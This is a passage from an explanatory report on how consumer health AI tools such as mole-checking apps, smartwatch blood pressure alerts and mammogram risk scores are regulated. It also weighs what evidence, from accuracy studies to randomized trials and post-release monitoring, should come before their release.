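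The FDA's test for low risk focuses on physical dangers. A product fails if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses a hazardous technology such as lasers or radiation. The test does not cover harm from follow-up care, although this is the main way most classifiers can harm a healthy user. The agency warns that being covered by its wellness policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

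The rules on decision-support software are stricter for products sold to the public. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals is not a medical device, provided they can review the reasons for its advice and need not rely on it. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that gives recommendations to patients remains a medical device. So does software that analyzes medical images, which include ordinary photographs analyzed for a medical purpose.

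The FDA's examples of devices include a program that judges whether a skin lesion is malignant and one that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough. A mole app and a cough classifier like those developed during the pandemic would therefore count as devices. The agency can choose not to enforce its requirements for some patient software it considers low-risk.

### Skin cancer software in the United States

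An FDA order published in March 2026 moved two kinds of skin cancer device from class III to class II. The order concerned MelaFind, approved in 2011, which photographs a lesion at several wavelengths of light, and Nevisense, approved in 2017, which measures a lesion's electrical resistance. Dermatologists use them for more information when deciding whether to take a biopsy.

Future devices of this type must meet several special controls:

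- The device must detect at least 90% of the lesions most likely to spread, unless the company can justify a lower figure on clinical grounds.
- Doctors using the device must classify lesions more accurately than doctors without it.
- Representative users, such as dermatologists, must select the test lesions, and the company must justify how many benign look-alikes it includes.
- The company must collect data after release, unless the FDA decides that the earlier evidence is enough.

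The rule on selecting lesions addresses the spectrum effect by requiring test cases that resemble those on which doctors will use the device. A consumer app tested on the same principle would need moles that members of the public had chosen and photographed themselves. None of the nine studies in Freeman and colleagues' review tested apps this way.

The order covers prescription use by doctors trained in skin cancer, after somebody has already found a suspicious lesion, so it does not help a company that wants to sell such an app. The FDA states that screening and triage fall outside the order and that it would need additional data to consider them. It also says that the devices would present different risks if untrained people used them. These limits probably explain why the search of app stores in late 2023 found 41 dermatology apps, none with FDA approval.

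The agency may have accepted a change of intended user from clinicians to the public for Apple's alert, but taken a different position on skin devices, because of what happens when the software finds nothing. Apple's watch sends no alert, and a missed case of high blood pressure usually leaves time for a later check. A skin app tells the user that a mole is low risk, and if the mole is a melanoma, a delay of a few months can matter a great deal.

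In July 2022 the FDA asked a panel of outside advisers about even the limited change for dermatologists, and most thought there was too little information to write adequate special controls. Several wanted studies of real-world use. They also said that the required accuracy should depend on whether the user is a dermatologist, a general doctor or a layperson, and should be higher for a device that works alone. The FDA added some of the controls they suggested but did not agree that it needed more real-world data first, partly because doctors use these devices only as an aid.

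### European classes

European law sorts medical devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. For most class I products, the manufacturer declares that the product meets the rules. From class IIa upward, an independent certifying organization called a notified body has to check this. A product that meets the rules carries a CE mark, which the UK also accepts for now.

SkinVision was first sold as a class I device under an older EU directive, and it was in that class when the insurer CZ offered it to 2.2 million Dutch adults. NICE, which advises the English health service, records in *Regulatory information* that the UK's device regulator, the MHRA, had no reports of safety problems. But the MHRA thought that SkinVision and two similar products should be in class IIa, because a missed diagnosis poses a moderate risk. DERM, a skin cancer classifier that hospitals use, already had a class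 IIa certificate in the UK in 2022, so for a time software for clinics was in a stricter class than an app for people with no medical training.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which replaced the directive, moved most diagnostic software into higher risk classes. Its Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa, and in IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Business Reporter's *From wellness to medical device*, a promotional article about SkinVision, cites an analysis of more than 2,000 older software products, of which 53% had been in class I and 55% are now in class IIa.

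SkinVision (2025) announced in August that it had reached class IIa and called this "Europe's Top Medical Certification", although classes IIb and III are higher. Skin Analytics says its product DERM has since reached class III for detecting cancer without a clinician's review.

The gap between the two products probably comes from their intended use. DERM can decide on its own that a hospital patient needs no specialist, while SkinVision's *Instructions for Use* describe an "immediate indication of risk" for laypeople. In practice the difference may be small, because a SkinVision user who trusts a low-risk rating and stays home also goes without a specialist, and in either case no clinician has reviewed the decision.

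The higher class gives buyers more assurance because someone other than the company has now examined the evidence. It still does not require a trial showing that the product improves health, and Oosterhoff and colleagues found no such trial for these apps.

### Chatbots, body scans and a risk score for sale

These rules do not clearly cover general-purpose chatbots. Read literally, the FDA's position that software advising patients is a device would cover a chatbot that tells a woman her mole looks like melanoma. But the legal definition of a device depends on intended use, and a company can argue that it sells a general assistant that is not intended for diagnosis. The company may therefore not need the evidence that the FDA requires from the maker of an app that only checks moles, even if both products receive the same photograph.

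Ordinary device review would also be hard to apply. Apple and Viz.ai each had to test one program for one condition. A chatbot answers questions about thousands of conditions, from whatever description or picture the user provides, so no single sensitivity or specificity could describe it. Because a quarter of US adults use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, this is probably the largest gap in the rules.

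Regulators check the scanners used for commercial body scans, but in general no regulator assesses whether scanning a healthy person is worthwhile. *Commercial imaging screening tests* (McCartney, 2026), a briefing note from the University of St Andrews, quotes the World Health Organization (WHO)'s warning that the promotion of screening tests without evidence "is not regulated and is a growing concern". The WHO calls the result "wild screening".

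McCartney cites a US study of 16,400 brain MRI scans of research volunteers, in which 17% showed some abnormality but the researchers recommended follow-up for only 3.7%. In another study of 1,376 volunteers, almost 40% of those who had CT scans had an incidental finding, and the researchers thought that nine people clearly benefited from an earlier diagnosis, or about one for every 60 people with a finding. McCartney adds that even those nine may only have learned of their disease sooner, with the same outcome.

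In June 2025 the FDA authorized Clairity Breast, AI software that analyzes a mammogram from the past 12 months and estimates a woman's chance of a breast cancer diagnosis within five years. A risk below 1.7% counts as average and one above 3% as high. *Even if AI can improve breast cancer risk prediction* (Schwitzer, 2026) reported in October that Everlywell, a US digital health company, had begun selling the estimate to women that year for $249, without a doctor's order. Its value in that setting is uncertain.

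A woman just above the higher cutoff has about a 97% chance of not being diagnosed with breast cancer in the next five years. She may still have extra scans and biopsies, or take a drug to lower her risk. Schwitzer quotes the family doctor Kenny Lin, who points out that in trials these drugs reduced breast cancer diagnoses but not deaths. Nobody knows whether more accurate predictions would change that. The danger for a woman with a low score is that she will skip her next mammogram.

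Clairity's developers trained the model on mammograms matched with outcomes over the next five years. Like other AI risk scores for mammograms, it predicts diagnoses and does not separate harmful cancers from harmless ones. Gilbert Welch, also quoted by Schwitzer, says the useful test would identify who is likely to die of breast cancer.

### False claims about mole apps

Advertising law can apply to products that device regulators have not stopped. In February 2015 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against the marketers of two phone apps, MelApp and Mole Detective. Users photographed a mole, and the app rated its melanoma risk as low, medium or high. The FTC alleged that the marketers lacked adequate evidence for claiming that the apps could assess melanoma risk, even at an early stage.

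MelApp's marketer, Health Discovery Corporation, agreed to give up $17,963, about the price of 9,000 downloads. Mole Detective's original developer gave up $3,930. The FTC settled with the last defendant in August 2015 for $58,623, but suspended the payment because he could not afford it. The settlements barred the marketers of both apps from claiming to detect melanoma without adequate evidence, and the February settlements specified that this evidence include testing on people.

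These penalties were small and came three to four years after the apps went on sale. The cases concerned what the companies said, not what happened to users, so a company that advertises its app's accuracy truthfully can comply even if the app causes many unnecessary operations.

One commissioner, Maureen Ohlhausen, voted against the cases. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Maureen K. Ohlhausen* (2015), she accepted that the marketers had no evidence that their apps outperformed an unaided self-check with the ABCDE list (asymmetry, border, color, diameter and evolution), and she would have supported a complaint limited to that claim. She objected that the majority never specified what the apps should be more accurate than. She thought the settlements could be read as requiring apps to match a dermatologist, which the advertisements had not promised.

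The majority replied that a company whose tests showed 60% accuracy could advertise 60%. Overall accuracy is a poor basis for such a rule because an app can score well while missing every cancer, though the commission could presumably treat advertising that score as misleading. Ohlhausen's question, "Accurate compared to what?", is more useful, but companies rarely answer it.

### What screening committees ask

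National screening bodies judge a program by its effect on the health of the people invited. The UK National Screening Committee recommends a program only if it is likely to do more good than harm, and it assesses the test together with the invitations, follow-up, treatment and quality checks that come with it. McCartney quotes the committee's complaints that commercial companies often offer only a test, leave customers to find their own follow-up, and have no reliable studies showing that the test improves health. The health service then often has to repeat the tests.

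A device regulator and a screening committee can reach different conclusions about the same test without either being wrong. The regulator decides whether a company may sell it, and the committee decides whether a health service should offer it to everyone of a certain age. The committee can't stop private sales. A buyer who sees a CE mark or the words "FDA-cleared" may easily assume that the test has been assessed for both sale and population screening.

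### The sellers' case

Screening programs cover few diseases and miss many people. Apple notes that about half of adults worldwide who have high blood pressure don't know it, although guidelines already recommend routine checks. A watch that detects high blood pressure in two in five wearers with undiagnosed cases could help some of them, even if it would fail as a national screening program.

Ohlhausen makes the same argument about underserved people, for whom health apps "need not be as accurate as professional care" to be valuable. Lily Peng of Google was due to argue for consumer tools at the FDA's 2022 meeting on skin devices. The Hospitalist reports Google's finding that people want "a stepping stone" between what they can find online and what a professional would tell them, often about common conditions such as acne and poison ivy. *Skin Lesion Analyzers (SLAs)*, a position statement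 from the American Society for Dermatologic Surgery Association, however, opposes approval of any such product for laypeople. Dermatologic surgeons have experience with missed melanomas, but they also earn their living from the examinations that an app might replace.

Wider access is a good argument for these products only if they reach people without care, and the evidence on that is mixed. Everlywell's test requires a recent mammogram, so it can't help women who haven't been screened recently, and insurance does not cover its $249 price. SkinVision's Dutch users were much younger than most people with skin cancer. The argument is stronger for blood pressure alerts, because a wearer can check the result at home with a cuff, but someone with no regular doctor still has to find one before the alert can help.

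Sellers can also appeal to autonomy, since adults may spend their money on information about their own bodies, and many would accept a high risk of a false alarm for a small chance of finding something serious. That is a fair reason not to ban a test, but buyers can make that choice only if the company states how often a flag is wrong among people like them and whether early detection is known to help. Some of the burden also falls on others. In the SPOT trial, care cost €16 more for each person offered the app, and McCartney notes that general practitioners who handle commercial test results have fewer appointments left for patients who are ill.

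## What evidence should come before release

A company can't tell buyers how often its flags are wrong for people like them unless researchers have tested the product on such people. Buyers also need to know whether acting on a correct flag helps. Screening committees have spent decades working out what they need to know before offering a test to healthy people, and most of their questions also apply to products that no committee will assess.

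### Criteria from organized screening

In 1968 the WHO published *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* by Max Wilson and Gunnar Jungner, which set out ten principles (analyzed in Schielen, 2025). The principles call for an important health problem with a recognizable early stage and a course that doctors understand, a suitable test that people will accept, and an accepted treatment. They also call for enough facilities, an agreed policy on whom to treat, a reasonable cost, and case-finding that continues over time. None of them requires a randomized trial or directly requires that screening do more good than harm.

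The UK National Screening Committee's *Criteria for a population screening programme* (2022) requires high-quality randomized trials showing that the program reduces deaths or illness, and requires that its benefits outweigh harms such as overdiagnosis, false positives and false reassurance. The committee makes an exception for screening that only informs a choice, such as testing whether prospective parents carry cystic fibrosis. Trials then need to show only that the test measures risk accurately. A melanoma warning has little point unless it leads to treatment, which weakens any argument by a company that its app only informs people.

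A company can meet some of the 20 criteria by itself. It can validate its test and set the threshold after measuring the distribution of scores in the target population. But it can't provide the follow-up staff that the committee wants in place before a program starts. When an app goes on sale nationwide, general practitioners receive the flagged users whether or not they have the capacity to see them.

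### A sequence of studies

No single study can meet all these requirements, so it makes sense to run the cheap studies first. The study sizes in the table are for a mole app and come from the calculations below.

| Evidence | What it can settle | What it leaves open | Rough size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in users with their own phones | Sensitivity, specificity, failed photographs | What people do with a result | 1,000 people for specificity, 33,000 for melanoma sensitivity |
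| Projected predictive values | Whether most flags will be wrong | Whether accuracy holds up in practice | A calculation |
| Silent or limited release | Who signs up, how often the app flags | Whether results change people's health | A few thousand users |
| Randomized trial of access | Extra visits, operations and costs | Whether extra cancers mattered | 2,900 per group for benign care, 24,000 for cancers found |
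| Trial of advanced disease or death | Whether early detection helps | Effects of later versions | 99,000 per group for five years |
| Monitoring after release | Whether performance changes | What would have happened without the app | All users |

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes a similar sequence for software that helps doctors choose heart rhythm drugs: testing on old records, silent use, a randomized trial, and surveillance after release. The sequence doesn't include estimating predictive values for the general public, because the patients already have a diagnosis. Self-screening needs that step, as well as outcome evidence that can reveal overdiagnosis.

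### Accuracy in the hands of users

A consecutive sample includes everyone who meets the entry rules, in the order they arrive. For a mole app, researchers could enroll people who have just downloaded it and let them photograph whatever spots they choose with their own phones. The results would include photographs the app couldn't rate. A dermatologist who doesn't know the app's rating would examine each participant, and researchers would check a cancer registry a year later for cancers that both had missed.

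Studies of skin software still tend to start in the clinic. HealthDay describes a test of DERM+, which analyzes phone pictures taken through a magnifying lens. The patients in the test already had a lesion selected for biopsy. Of the 992 lesions analyzed, 513 (52%) were malignant, and another 82 images had failed the software's quality checks. That design suits software for specialists, but it can't show how an app would perform on spots that people pick at home.

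Studies of people examining their own skin are feasible. *Accuracy of mobile digital teledermoscopy*, by Janda, Horsham and colleagues, reports a randomized trial in which adults likely to develop skin cancer examined themselves with phones. SkinVision (2026) announced in March that it would run a trial with the Mayo Clinic, which has a financial interest in the technology, to meet FDA requirements. The trial will evaluate the app's performance and intended use, so it may supply accuracy figures for American users, but the company did not say it would count follow-on care.

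Specificity is easy to measure. In a sample of 1,000 users without melanoma, a measured specificity of 78% has a 95% confidence interval of about 75% to 81%. Researchers barely need a reference standard, because if 0.3% of users have melanoma, an app can correctly flag at most 0.3% of users. If it flags 22% of users, it wrongly flags at least 21.7% of all users. A company could estimate the false-positive rate from a few weeks of use, before anyone has a biopsy.

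Measuring an app's sensitivity precisely takes a large study, because few participants will have the disease. In SPOT, the Dutch trial of SkinVision, about 0.3% of participants had a melanoma diagnosis within a year. At that rate, a study would need about 33,000 people to observe 100 melanomas (100 / 0.003). If the app caught 80 of the 100, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 71% to 87%. With 25 melanomas, which would take about 8,300 people, the same 80% detection rate would give a range of 61% to 91%.

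Following fewer people for longer is a poor substitute, because a melanoma that appears in the third year may not have existed when the person took the photograph. The general public would also yield fewer cases than SPOT's volunteers, who had 2.8 times as many malignant and premalignant lesions as the customers who ignored the invitation. If melanoma follows the same ratio, finding 100 cases would take about 93,000 people.

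A cheaper compromise is to ask patients with a dermatology appointment to photograph their spots at home first. Researchers could then measure sensitivity separately for thin and thick melanomas and weight the results by the proportion of each found among self-screeners. The results would reflect bad lighting and shaky hands, but the study would still miss people who never notice the right spot.

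### Reporting standards and appraisal tools

Reporting guidelines list what researchers should disclose about such studies, and appraisal tools help reviewers decide how much to trust the results.

Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, adapted an established checklist for accuracy studies to cover AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, the additions cover where the data came from, how people labeled and processed them, and whether researchers tested the system on outside data and checked its fairness. A study can follow the guideline fully and still test the wrong people, but readers would be able to see that it had. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* adds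 that the checklist's length may deter researchers and that it will help only if journals and regulators adopt it.

QUADAS-3, published in February 2026, is the current version of the main tool for appraising accuracy studies. The University of Bristol describes six phases. Reviewers state their question, describe the ideal trial that would answer it, draw a diagram of how participants moved through the real study, and choose which accuracy estimates to assess. They then judge each estimate's risk of bias in four areas: participants, the test, the target condition and the analysis. For the first three, they also judge whether the study fits the question. Finally, they make an overall judgment.

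Describing the ideal trial first makes the gaps in a study easier to see. For a mole app, the ideal trial would enroll ordinary adults who photograph their own spots, and verify every result. All nine studies in Freeman and colleagues' review of skin apps would raise concerns by that standard, because none of them had people photograph their own skin with their own phones.

*Quadas-3* (2026) explains that the tool also assesses each estimate separately, whereas the previous version assessed the whole study. A single rating would hide differences like the one in the Basel study, where SkinVision's sensitivity was about twice as high against one reference standard as against the other. For comparisons between software and clinicians, *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* notes that current guidance recommends also using QUADAS-C.

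Reviews that use these tools find that patient selection is a common weakness. In *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, 27 of 29 studies had a low risk of bias in how they ran the software, but 18 had a high or unclear risk in how they selected patients. *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence* rated 96% of its studies as of unclear or high concern on whether the patients matched the intended use. Both reviews used an AI adaptation of the older QUADAS-2. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies, Real-World Applicability, and Ethical Principles*, a 2026 review, reported that an official AI version was still in development.

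### Projection and silent release

Once researchers have measured an app's sensitivity and specificity in users, Bayes' rule gives its predictive values at any prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.3% and a specificity of 78%, even an app that caught every melanoma would be right about only one in 74 of the people it flagged. A company should do this calculation before anyone pays for a trial, because it can rule out a product early.

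A good projection isn't enough evidence for release, because it assumes that users will resemble the people in the accuracy study. In a *silent trial*, the software runs on real users' data but nobody sees its output. Researchers compare that output with what doctors later find, and check how often data are missing or a user is unlike anyone in the training set. *AI as an intervention* recommends such trials because they expose a model to conditions that differ naturally from those it was trained on, without affecting care. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance for silent trials and wide variation in what researchers call "silent".

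A watch maker could easily compute blood pressure alerts for a year without sending them, and then lend arm cuffs to a random sample of wearers with and without a hidden alert. This would show how many healthy wearers would have had a false alert in a year, a figure now extrapolated from Apple's study of 187 people.

Withholding results is harder for a mole app, because someone who photographs a mole expects an answer. Dermatologists could answer every user while the software's rating stayed hidden. This costs more, so it would probably suit a release limited to one region. Such a release would also show who signs up, and the Dutch experience suggests that users' cancer rate will differ from that of their neighbors.

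### A randomized trial of access

Accuracy studies can't show whether users visit a doctor more often, skip visits they needed or have moles removed for no reason. A trial that gives some people the product and withholds it from others can. The number of people each group needs is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the expected rates in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

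SPOT found skin cancer in 2.7% of the app group and 2.3% of the controls. A trial would need roughly 24,000 people per group to detect a difference of that size reliably. SPOT had 11,473 people in the app group and 7,536 controls, which gave it only about a 41% chance of detecting the difference, so its inconclusive cancer result is unsurprising.

A trial needs only about 2,900 people per group to detect the difference in care for benign lesions (3.9% against 2.6%). A trial of moderate size will therefore often show the harm clearly but leave the benefit in doubt. Supporters of a product can fairly object to this imbalance, and a larger trial would correct it.

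Low uptake greatly reduces a trial's statistical power. If half of the people offered an app use it, the average difference between the groups halves and the trial needs four times as many people. When the insurer CZ offered SkinVision to 2.2 million customers, 0.9% used it to rate a spot. Even if the app raised the detection of malignant and premalignant lesions among its users by 1.4 percentage points, as the raw insurance figures suggest, a trial that randomized the offer would need over 20 million people per group. Researchers should therefore randomize people after they sign up, as in SPOT.

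Taking part in SPOT may have prompted its controls to see a doctor. A new trial could add a third group that gets only a reminder and a fourth that researchers follow only through records, but each extra group would make the trial larger.

### Advanced disease and death

If an access trial finds more cancers in the app group, the cause could be early detection or overdiagnosis. Counting advanced cancers avoids most of this problem, because overdiagnosed cancers rarely reach an advanced stage. If screening works, the group offered the app should eventually have fewer advanced cancers than the control group.

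The NHS-Galleri trial evaluated a blood test for a signal shared by many types of cancer. It enrolled 142,250 people aged 50 to 77 in England who had no symptoms. According to Levin-Scherz (2026), all of them were asked to give blood three times, a year apart, but the researchers ran the test on samples from only half. More than 88% returned to give the final sample. Both groups had the same appointments, so attending them could not lead one group to see a doctor more often than the other.

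The NHS-Galleri trial's main comparison was the number of stage III and IV diagnoses across 12 cancers. LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026) reports that the rate in the tested group was 1.03 times that in the control group (range 0.92 to 1.14), so the trial missed its main goal. The trial also found fewer stage IV cancers in the tested group. Together, these results suggest that the test moved some diagnoses from stage IV to stage III. Data on deaths are needed to show whether those patients live longer. An editorial published with the results concluded that the test isn't ready for population-wide screening.

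A mole app could copy the design by having the control group submit photographs too. This would raise an ethical problem, because some stored pictures would show melanomas that nobody had looked at. Researchers could reduce the risk by telling every participant to see a doctor about any spot that worries them, but this advice would bring back the reminder.

Such a trial would have to be large. If 0.3% of participants develop melanoma each year and one in ten of these cancers is advanced at diagnosis, 0.15% of the control group would be diagnosed with advanced melanoma over five years. Detecting a 30% reduction would take about 99,000 people per group, and detecting a 20% reduction about 235,000. Both rates are guesses, but other plausible values would also require a very large trial.

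### Monitoring after release

Software, cameras and users all change after release. A company can track the share of photographs its app flags each month and the share it fails to rate. A sudden jump in either would suggest that an update or a new phone model had altered the results. To find missed cancers, the company has to link its user records to a cancer registry.

A company selling a skin app to the public should report the share of all its users' melanomas that the app cleared, because an app can miss many melanomas and still have a high negative predictive value. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence as a Medical Device*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, reports surveillance data on a classifier that assesses suspicious skin lesions. The classifier's negative predictive value for melanoma was 99.9%, meaning that about one in 1,000 lesions it cleared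 was a melanoma. But if 0.3% of users have melanoma, the skin app with 80% sensitivity and 78% specificity also has a negative predictive value of 99.9%, and it misses a fifth of the melanomas. A value of 99.9% is more impressive for suspicious lesions, where melanoma is presumably more common.

Monitoring also needs a rule, set in advance, for when to withdraw a product. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organizations monitor and retire models. Monitoring has no control group, so a rise in melanoma diagnoses among users could come from the app or from a hot summer that prompted people to check their skin.

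### Net benefit

*Net benefit* combines correct flags and false alarms in one number. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models in* nested case–control studies gives the formula as

net benefit = *TP* / *n* − (*FP* / *n*) × *p*ₜ / (1 − *p*ₜ)

*TP* and *FP* are the numbers of true and false positives among *n* people. The *threshold probability*, *p*ₜ, is the lowest chance of disease at which a person would want the next step, such as a biopsy. It differs from the classifier's own threshold, which is a score. If missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary procedure, *p*ₜ is 1 / (4 + 1), or 20%. At a *p*ₜ of 5%, a missed case counts as much as 19 unnecessary procedures, as *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests or prediction models* explains.

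The table applies the formula to 10,000 users of the skin app, 100 of whom have cancer. It shows net benefit per 10,000 users to make the figures easier to read.

| Policy | True positives | False positives | Net benefit at *p*ₜ = 5% | Net benefit at *p*ₜ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees a dermatologist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| People flagged by the app do | 80 | 2,178 | −35 | +36 |
| Everybody does | 100 | 9,900 | −421 | −102 |

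If *p*ₜ is 5%, each false alarm cancels out 1/19 of a correct flag, so the 2,178 false alarms cancel out 115 correct flags, and the app is worse than nothing. If *p*ₜ is 2%, each cancels out 1/49, and using the app is as good as finding 36 cancers with no false alarms. The app is better than nothing only when *p*ₜ is below the positive predictive value, here 3.5%. Within one group of users, the app can therefore be worthwhile for people who mind a missed cancer very much and harmful for people who dread needless surgery.

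The formula counts every confirmed cancer as a benefit, even a harmless one. In the earlier thought experiment, 80 of the 100 cancers were harmless, so the app would find 16 harmful cancers and overdiagnose 64 people. If each overdiagnosis counted as no worse than a false alarm, which is generous to the app, net benefit at 2% would fall from +36 to about −30. Researchers can calculate net benefit from an accuracy study, but for cancer screening they also need an estimate of overdiagnosis, which such a study can't provide.

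### Evidence in proportion to follow-on care

The threshold probability depends on what happens after a flag. A false blood pressure alert should lead to seven days of measurements with an arm cuff, as Lin describes. A false melanoma alert leads to a dermatologist visit, and sometimes to surgery and a scar. It seems reasonable to ask for less evidence for blood pressure alerts than for melanoma alerts.

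If ten million people used the Apple Watch's hypertension alert and 20% of them had undiagnosed high blood pressure, about 820,000 would get a correct alert and 640,000 a false one. In *How Good is the Apple Watch at Detecting Hypertension?*, Folmsbee, who works in primary care, argues that all 1.46 million would compete with people who are already ill for appointments, and that somewhat better sensitivity or specificity would hardly change this.

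He calculated his total by assuming that everyone goes straight to a doctor. If wearers checked their blood pressure with a cuff first, most of the 640,000 would have no reason to book a visit, and the cost would fall mainly on those who own no cuff or ignore the advice to use one. A company could use a limited release to measure how many people check with a cuff first.

Among 1,000 eligible American adults, about 295 have undiagnosed high blood pressure. The watch would correctly alert 122 of them and falsely alert 54 other people. If a 10% chance of high blood pressure justifies a week of measurements with a cuff, the watch's net benefit is 116 per 1,000, compared with 217 for asking everyone to use a cuff. The watch has the higher net benefit only for people who would want at least a 21% chance before using a cuff. Most people ignore general advice to check their blood pressure, so the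 watch may still do more good in practice, but a trial should compare it with an offer of a free cuff.

Besides the cost of the next step, it matters whether the confirming test puts people in a group that doctors know how to treat. A week of cuff readings mostly does, because doctors already diagnose and treat high blood pressure from cuff readings. An electrocardiogram that confirms a brief episode of atrial fibrillation doesn't, because the main evidence for anticoagulants comes from patients with clinical disease. A biopsy that confirms a small melanoma doesn't show whether it would ever have caused harm.

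On this reasoning, a blood pressure alert could go on sale after accuracy studies and a limited release, with a randomized comparison running alongside. A mole app should first be tested in a trial that randomly assigns people to get access to it, because its false alarms can lead to surgery and its false reassurance can delay melanoma treatment. An atrial fibrillation alert falls in between, because the confirming test is harmless but later treatment can cause bleeding. The company should therefore have to show what happens after its alerts in the age groups where doctors would prescribe treatment.

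### The case for earlier release

Delaying release does harm if the product works. Suppose a mole app reduced advanced melanoma by 30%. On the earlier assumptions, a million users would have about 300 advanced melanomas a year without it, so each year of delay would mean 90 that the app could have prevented. If the app has no such effect, early release to a million people would instead lead to about 13,000 extra claimants for benign lesions and €16 million in extra care spending each year, at SPOT's rates. A trial is needed because nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

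Home test kits give some idea of what happens without strong evidence requirements. The BBC's *Health DIY tests often inaccurate, study says* describes research on kits sold in the UK. Most claimed high accuracy, some above 98%, but the evidence was often not public. The researchers thought 60% of the kits could lead to a wrong result or action. Hillier, Deeks and colleagues (2025), in *Direct-to-consumer self-tests sold in the UK in 2023*, found the studies behind such kits too poorly designed and reported to judge, and releasing the kits early had not produced the missing evidence.

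A company may also replace its software several times before a five-year trial produces results. But much of what the trial measures does not depend on the version. How people react to a warning, how many biopsies follow a referral and whether finding a thin melanoma early saves lives will change slowly. Researchers can let the company update the app during the trial and test each version's accuracy separately on stored photographs.

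Randomized trials are expensive, as *AI as an intervention* notes, but running one as part of a rollout can cover much of the cost. A company or insurer can give access to a random half of the people who sign up and have the others wait. A melanoma trial with 99,000 people per group would need about 7% of the three million users SkinVision reports worldwide. The people who wait keep their existing care, and registries or insurance records can supply the outcomes.

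For some questions this may be the only practical design. If alerts for atrial fibrillation prevent about 3% of strokes in older wearers, as the calculation for Heartline suggested, detecting the effect within a year would take more than a million wearers in each group. No university can supply that many watches, but a manufacturer can switch a function on for half of the watches people already wear, if the wearers consent and link their health records.

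Health services can randomize by clinic instead of by person. A trial registration reproduced by Syfrah describes about 30 primary care centers in Sweden, Germany, Scotland, the Netherlands and Australia, half of which use the skin cancer tool Dermalyser while the rest work as usual. Randomizing by clinic suits tools that doctors use. For self-screening, an insurer could randomize by region, though low uptake would again weaken the comparison.

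### Everyone or high-risk groups

Offering a product only to people at high risk reduces the number of people needed to study it and raises its positive predictive value. In a group with a melanoma rate of 1.2% a year, four times SPOT's, observing 100 melanomas takes about 8,300 people instead of 33,000. The positive predictive value rises from 1.1% to 4.2%, and the trial of advanced melanoma needs about 25,000 people per group instead of 99,000.

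But high-risk groups contain a minority of the cases. If a tenth of the population has four times the risk of everyone else, that tenth has 31% of the melanomas, and the other 69% occur in people who would not be offered the app. High-risk people also tend to have more unusual moles, so specificity may be lower. In Basel, where all the patients were at high risk, the app produced 224 flags for five melanomas. Many high-risk people already see a dermatologist, so the app adds less for them.

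Screening bodies set slightly different requirements for targeted programs. The UK National Screening Committee's *Criteria for a targeted screening programme* (2022) requires accuracy data from the population in which the test will be used and evidence-based eligibility rules. It also requires evidence that follow-up tests can identify which people would benefit from treatment and which would not. Biopsy can't yet do this for small melanomas, and episode length only partly does it for atrial fibrillation.

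In its *Evidence review criteria* (2013, last updated in 2022), the committee accepts that randomized trials may be unethical or impractical in some high-risk groups, but it still expects them where they are feasible. It also warns that a lower standard of evidence could lead health services to adopt too many targeted programs. A seller could exploit that lower standard by describing its customers as high-risk.

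Age is the simplest way to define the group. Researchers cited in Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) recommend starting skin cancer screening with age bands because risk rises so clearly with age. Their survey covered one academic practice and had a response rate of about 53%, so it provides little evidence about other places. The case for age limits is stronger for atrial fibrillation, since stroke risk rises with age and the treatment trials enrolled older people.

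Starting with a high-risk group is sensible, because a trial there needs only a quarter as many people to show whether screening is beneficial. A good result would not justify selling the product to everyone. Younger and healthier users have milder disease, different conditions that mimic it, and less to gain, so the company would need new accuracy data and a new projection before selling to them. Until then, it would also have to limit use to the high-risk group, and an app that asks for a user's age cannot check the answer.
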